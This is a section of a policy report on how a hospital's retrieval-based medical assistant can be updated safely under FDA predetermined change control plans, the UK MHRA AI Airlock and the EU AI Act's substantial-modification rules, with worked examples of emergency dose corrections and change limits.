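### Emergency changes

When the regulator warns that a dose is dangerous, the hospital can't wait two weeks for an unseen run and a partial release. The quickest response is often to have the assistant refer questions about that drug to the pharmacy instead of answering them. This takes minutes and requires no new medical text, though the block has to recognise the drug's brand names and common misspellings.

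The staff can then prepare the correction. Two pharmacists should confirm the new dose against the regulator's own notice, because an attacker could present a false dose as an urgent correction. The update should remove the old passages and saved answers. The staff should test the questions it affects, along with a few about drugs with similar names. All of this could take less than an hour.

The hospital should complete the skipped stages within a few days. If a later test fails, it should block answers about the drug again, because a rollback would restore the dangerous dose. Emergency changes also count towards the budget. Lonkar recommends setting the risk categories before anyone evaluates a change, which keeps staff from calling a routine update an emergency after it fails. If the hospital needs the emergency route every month, its normal process is probably too slow.

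## Approving a range of changes in advance

The hospital can set its own rules for testing and releasing updates. But if a regulator has approved the assistant, some changes need the regulator's permission too. The regulator can give that permission once, in advance, by approving a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. These plans are the most developed official form of bounded update.

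The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2019, it proposed approving plans for future changes to a device in advance. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows an approved plan. The agency's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a 2024 edition with the same title. In both editions, the recommended plan contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

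### Whether the assistant is a medical device

The rules apply only if the assistant counts as a device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for its advisers, describes, for example, software that analyses a particular patient and tells a doctor how to treat them as a device, and a tool for training doctors as probably not one.

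An in-between case is a phone app where the user names a herb and a drug to take together, and the app summarises the interactions reported in the literature. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against such an app because the risk is low. A generative version could go beyond looking up known facts by inventing an interaction or recommending a different combination.

The hospital's assistant could fall on either side. "What is the maximum dose of this drug?" is a lookup, while "What dose should I give this 70-year-old with kidney disease?" is a request for advice about a patient. Suppose the FDA does regulate the assistant and treats the hospital as its manufacturer.

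### The three parts of a plan

The description lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every copy of the device will get the same ones. If a company sold the assistant to 50 hospitals with different guidelines, it would have to explain in its plan which local conditions justify a local change.

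The protocol has four components. The FDA wrote much of its advice for devices whose models the manufacturer retrains, so the hospital would have to adapt it:

| Component | For a retrained model | For the hospital's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Sources of new data, and how test data stay separate from training data | Permitted sources, admission checks, and test questions that the people preparing the update can't see |
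| Retraining | Which parts of the model change, and what triggers the change | How the software splits, embeds and indexes passages |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, pass marks and statistical tests | The same, with separate results for the questions an update affects |
| Update procedures | Release, notice to users and monitoring | The same, with a way to restore the old snapshot and its index |

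In one of the FDA's invented examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its ability to detect real emergencies must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. This resembles the rule that did best in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. That rule compared each new version with every approved one.

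If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. For the hospital, a server crash during the test could qualify, but a disappointing score wouldn't. This rule makes it harder to repeat a test until an update passes by luck.

The impact assessment compares the device with each change made separately to the device with no changes. It describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, how one change affects another, and what all the changes do together. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making any changes, so the combined effect it describes is a prediction. The hospital would still have to measure the combined effect as the updates accumulate, for example against a change budget.

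### What still needs a new submission

The FDA's examples, all invented, show where a plan stops:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | A claim to predict an emergency before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | More smartphones, if their cameras meet a set standard | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use |
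| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for one group of patients | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

The ventilator company made a change that its plan listed, but it couldn't follow the testing protocol, so the change needed a new submission. The same could happen at the hospital. If its protocol requires two pharmacists to grade the answers and only one is available one month, the plan doesn't cover that month's update.

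The collapsed-lung detector was as accurate as the approved feeding-tube check and used the same collection of images, but it still needed a new submission because it did something the plan didn't include. A change under a plan generally has to keep the device within its intended use, even if the test results are good.

Revising the plan usually requires a submission too. A manufacturer that departs from an approved plan may be selling its device illegally. Very small changes don't belong in a plan, because the manufacturer only has to document them, not submit them. Correcting a spelling error in a guideline would probably require only documentation, but correcting a decimal point in a dose might require a submission.

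The law also limits how far losses can spread from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are comparable to an approved one. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that existed before any changes under that plan, so a slow decline under the plan doesn't lower the standard for new devices. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, that version can serve as the comparison. Like adopting a new reference snapshot, this risks accepting earlier losses.

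### A plan for the hospital assistant

The hospital's plan could permit two document changes:

| | New edition of a guideline | Guideline for a newly adopted drug |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Same subject and same patients; the old edition leaves in the same update | Adults only, in a specialty the assistant already covers |
| Tests | Answers give the new doses; answers about other drugs stay the same | Answers give the right dose; the assistant doesn't apply it to children |
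| Pass marks | No wrong dose among the affected questions, and any loss of accuracy within the set margin | The same |
| Release | Everyone at once, after an unseen run | 5% of users for a week, then everyone |

The plan would exclude checklists for diagnosing patients from their symptoms. Adding one would let doctors type in a patient's symptoms and get a diagnosis, a use the FDA never reviewed the assistant for. The exclusion would apply even though a checklist has the same format as a guideline for a new drug, is signed by the same committee, and may come to the same number of passages.

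The difference won't always be clear from a file name. The guideline for the new drug may contain a chapter on recognising the disease the drug treats. Someone has to read the guideline and either remove that chapter or ask the FDA about it first.

The two permitted changes can also interact. Suppose a new edition raises the dose of one drug in the same month that the hospital adopts a second drug, which slows the body's removal of the first. Each guideline can pass its own tests while a patient who takes both drugs gets too much of the first. The staff should test the two changes together, in the snapshot that will go live, with questions about patients who take both drugs.

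The plan should also include the hospital's emergency procedure for urgent dose warnings. If the only approved route includes a week-long unseen run, a hospital that skips the run to make an urgent correction would be acting outside the plan when it most needs permission.

### How few devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

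The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and attribute the low number to unidentified barriers. The number may be low partly because the first guidance became final only in December 2024, near the end of the second of the three years. A manufacturer that doesn't expect to make significant changes also has no use for a plan. The 5.4% therefore doesn't show how many manufacturers wanted a plan and failed to get one.

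The study also checked what information about each plan was public. Of the 43 plans, 90% had a public list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. A hospital that buys a device with no public list may be unable to find out what the manufacturer can change without new approval. Among the notification schemes, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on contacting users directly. A revised instruction leaflet would be a poor way to tell doctors about changes to an assistant's maximum doses, which can happen overnight.

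### What the FDA has said about retrieval

The FDA's guidance on plans covers AI-enabled devices in general, and none of its examples involves a knowledge base. The FDA's 2024 document on generative devices is mainly about the underlying models. It warns that a manufacturer may have little control over another company's model and may not know when it changes. One of its questions to advisers distinguishes devices that only recall information from those that generate new recommendations. That distinction matters for retrieval, but the document proposes no policy.

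Its glossary shows why a knowledge base is hard to classify. A "locked" model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and nobody can update its parameters or configuration. A continually learning model takes in new data over time, and its output for a given input may differ after a change. The hospital's assistant has fixed weights, but updating its knowledge base can change its answer to the same question. The model behaves much like a locked one, apart from random variation, if the retrieved passages count as part of the input, but it isn't locked if they count as part of the configuration. The classification could matter a great deal because, by November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device with an unlocked model.

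In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives October 19, 2026 as the deadline for comments. Under the approach the FDA describes, it would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also describes a method for evaluating devices before approval that borrows from physician training and exams.

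Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper's 26 questions cover risk, evaluation before approval, monitoring afterwards, files on the underlying models, and AI agents. None of these topics is specific to retrieval, although an answer about monitoring could well apply to it. Arnold & Porter (2026), in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, expects the public comments to influence how the agency handles changes to generative products. For now, a hospital with a retrieval system would have to ask the FDA about its own case. The agency encourages manufacturers to do this before they submit a plan.

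### The AI Airlock

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, works with companies in its AI Airlock programme to find out how to test AI medical products. One product in the pilot, SmartGuideline, answers questions by retrieving text from verified clinical guidelines, much as the hospital's assistant does. Using verified guidelines limits what can enter the knowledge base, but the regulator still has to know whether the system finds the right passage and whether the model reports it correctly.

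The report on the programme's second phase, published in June 2026 and updated in July, found that statistical and clinical importance can differ. At the hospital, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 79% could be statistically significant in a very large test even if the additional wrong answers only left out a reference. The plan should therefore keep the hospital's rule that one dangerous answer blocks an update, whatever the overall accuracy.

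TORTUS, a company whose software drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, took part in this phase. Guardrails reduced the share of real notes with out-of-scope content from about 39% to 20%. One guardrail worked in simulation but had no significant effect in use. It may still have had some effect, but the simulation was a poor guide to its performance in the clinic.

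A change control plan depends heavily on tests before release, so the TORTUS result is a strong reason to include measurements after release too. The hospital could, for example, have a pharmacist grade a random sample of real answers in the week after each update. If the error rate is higher than in the offline test, the hospital should stop releasing updates under the plan until it knows why.

The second-phase report also called for guidance on predetermined change control plans. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada had agreed on five guiding principles for these plans in 2023. The principles are a common starting point, but a manufacturer also needs to know which changes and tests a regulator will accept.

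### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in a medical device that needs an outside body's approval before sale. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) defines which later changes count as a "substantial modification". A change does if both of these conditions hold:

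1. The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it changes the purpose for which someone assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But for systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

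The two articles overlap, but the exemption covers only systems that continue to learn, while the definition excludes any change that the provider planned. A provider whose system doesn't continue to learn may therefore be able to rely on the definition alone.

A hospital that bought its assistant could also become responsible for the new conformity assessment if its staff add diagnostic checklists that the supplier never planned for. Under Article 25, whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

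These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Whether a new document counts

Neither article mentions knowledge bases, so lawyers can classify a document update in at least three ways.

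It is hard to defend treating a new guideline as just input that leaves the system unchanged. A retrieved passage does fit the Act's definition of input data, which is data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. But unlike a patient's X-ray, which affects one patient's result, a guideline stays in the knowledge base and can affect thousands of answers. Lewis and colleagues made most of their system's answers about office-holders wrong just by swapping the index, which matters because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate.

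Updating the knowledge base could count as continued learning, because the assistant gives better answers as it gets new information. But the Act's preamble describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. At the hospital, people choose the documents and the weights stay fixed. Write-back fits the description much better, since the assistant adds its own answers to the knowledge base without anyone deciding to. If only write-back counts as learning, the exemption in Article 43(4) covers the riskier practice but not a committee's careful revision. The Act does require providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones.

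It could also be an ordinary change to the system, which the provider judges by Article 3(23). This seems the best reading, because the answer then depends on what an update does:

| Update | Planned in the assessment? | Effect | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New edition of a guideline | Yes | New doses in some answers | No |
| Corrected spelling | No | None on compliance or purpose | No |
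| Re-splitting of all passages | No | Accuracy falls below the required level | Yes |
| Checklists for diagnosis | No | New purpose | Yes |

If a provider wrote "we will update the documents every month", every later update would in some sense be "planned", including the harmful ones. But the Act requires the technical documentation to describe in detail the changes determined in advance and the technical measures that keep the system compliant. This is close to the FDA's description and protocol. A plan that specifies the sources, subjects and tests is therefore much safer to rely on than a promise of regular updates.

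Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification. To be useful to operators of retrieval systems, the guidelines would have to explain how detailed a plan must be and whether documents are part of the system or part of its input.

### Why computing power is the wrong measure

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a simpler test to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. It does so if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test helps identify companies that retrain a model heavily, but it is of little use for assessing retrieval.

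The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose from about 10²³ training operations, so a third of the smallest such total is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The hospital's 40,000 passages contain roughly 10 million tokens. An embedding model with 300 million parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so embedding the whole collection takes

2 × (3 × 10⁸) × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁵ operations

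That is less than one five-millionth of the limit, and none of it is used for training. Yet replacing the collection could change the answer to every question about a dose. Correcting 10 mg to 5 mg also takes almost the same computing power as mistyping 5 mg as 50 mg.

### Approving the change or the result

The main argument for advance approval is speed. If each monthly update had to wait three months for permission, doctors would see a corrected dose three months late. Experts would also spend time every month reviewing changes that raise the same questions. Under a plan approved in advance, the hospital must choose its tests and pass marks before it knows the results, so it has less room to excuse a bad one.

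The main objection is that the categories in a plan describe the change made, not the resulting behaviour. "New edition of a guideline" covers both a reprint with one altered footnote and a revision that halves every dose. One new edition may affect five of the 3,000 logged questions, while another may affect 400 because it contains a hub passage.

Supporters can fairly reply that a plan also contains tests that measure behaviour, but this defence is only as good as the tests. The regulator approves them before anyone has seen the documents they will apply to, so they may leave out an important question. They can also work better in simulation than in use, as one of the TORTUS guardrails did.

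Tests of the assistant can also miss harm to other systems. In June 2026, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels research organisation, gave an example of an approved update that disrupts downstream systems. Suppose the hospital's prescribing software copies the first number in the assistant's answer into an order form. A new edition of a guideline then replaces "10 mg" with "5 to 10 mg, depending on weight". The assistant reports the new text correctly and passes every test, but the form now shows 5 mg for everyone. Grading the assistant's answers would not reveal this fault, so the protocol also has to include the programs that use those answers.

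A plan defined only by results would have the opposite weakness. If it allowed any change that kept accuracy within the margin, the hospital could add diagnostic checklists as long as the model still passed the old test questions. The FDA's preference for specific, listed changes prevents this.

The hospital can combine the two by setting a limit on effects for each permitted category. For example, it could release a new edition under the plan only if the edition affects fewer than 5% of logged questions and the prescribing software still reads every dose correctly. A person would review any edition that exceeds the limit, even though the change is of a permitted kind. If the reviewer finds that the assistant has begun to do something outside its intended use, the hospital would need the regulator's permission before releasing the edition.
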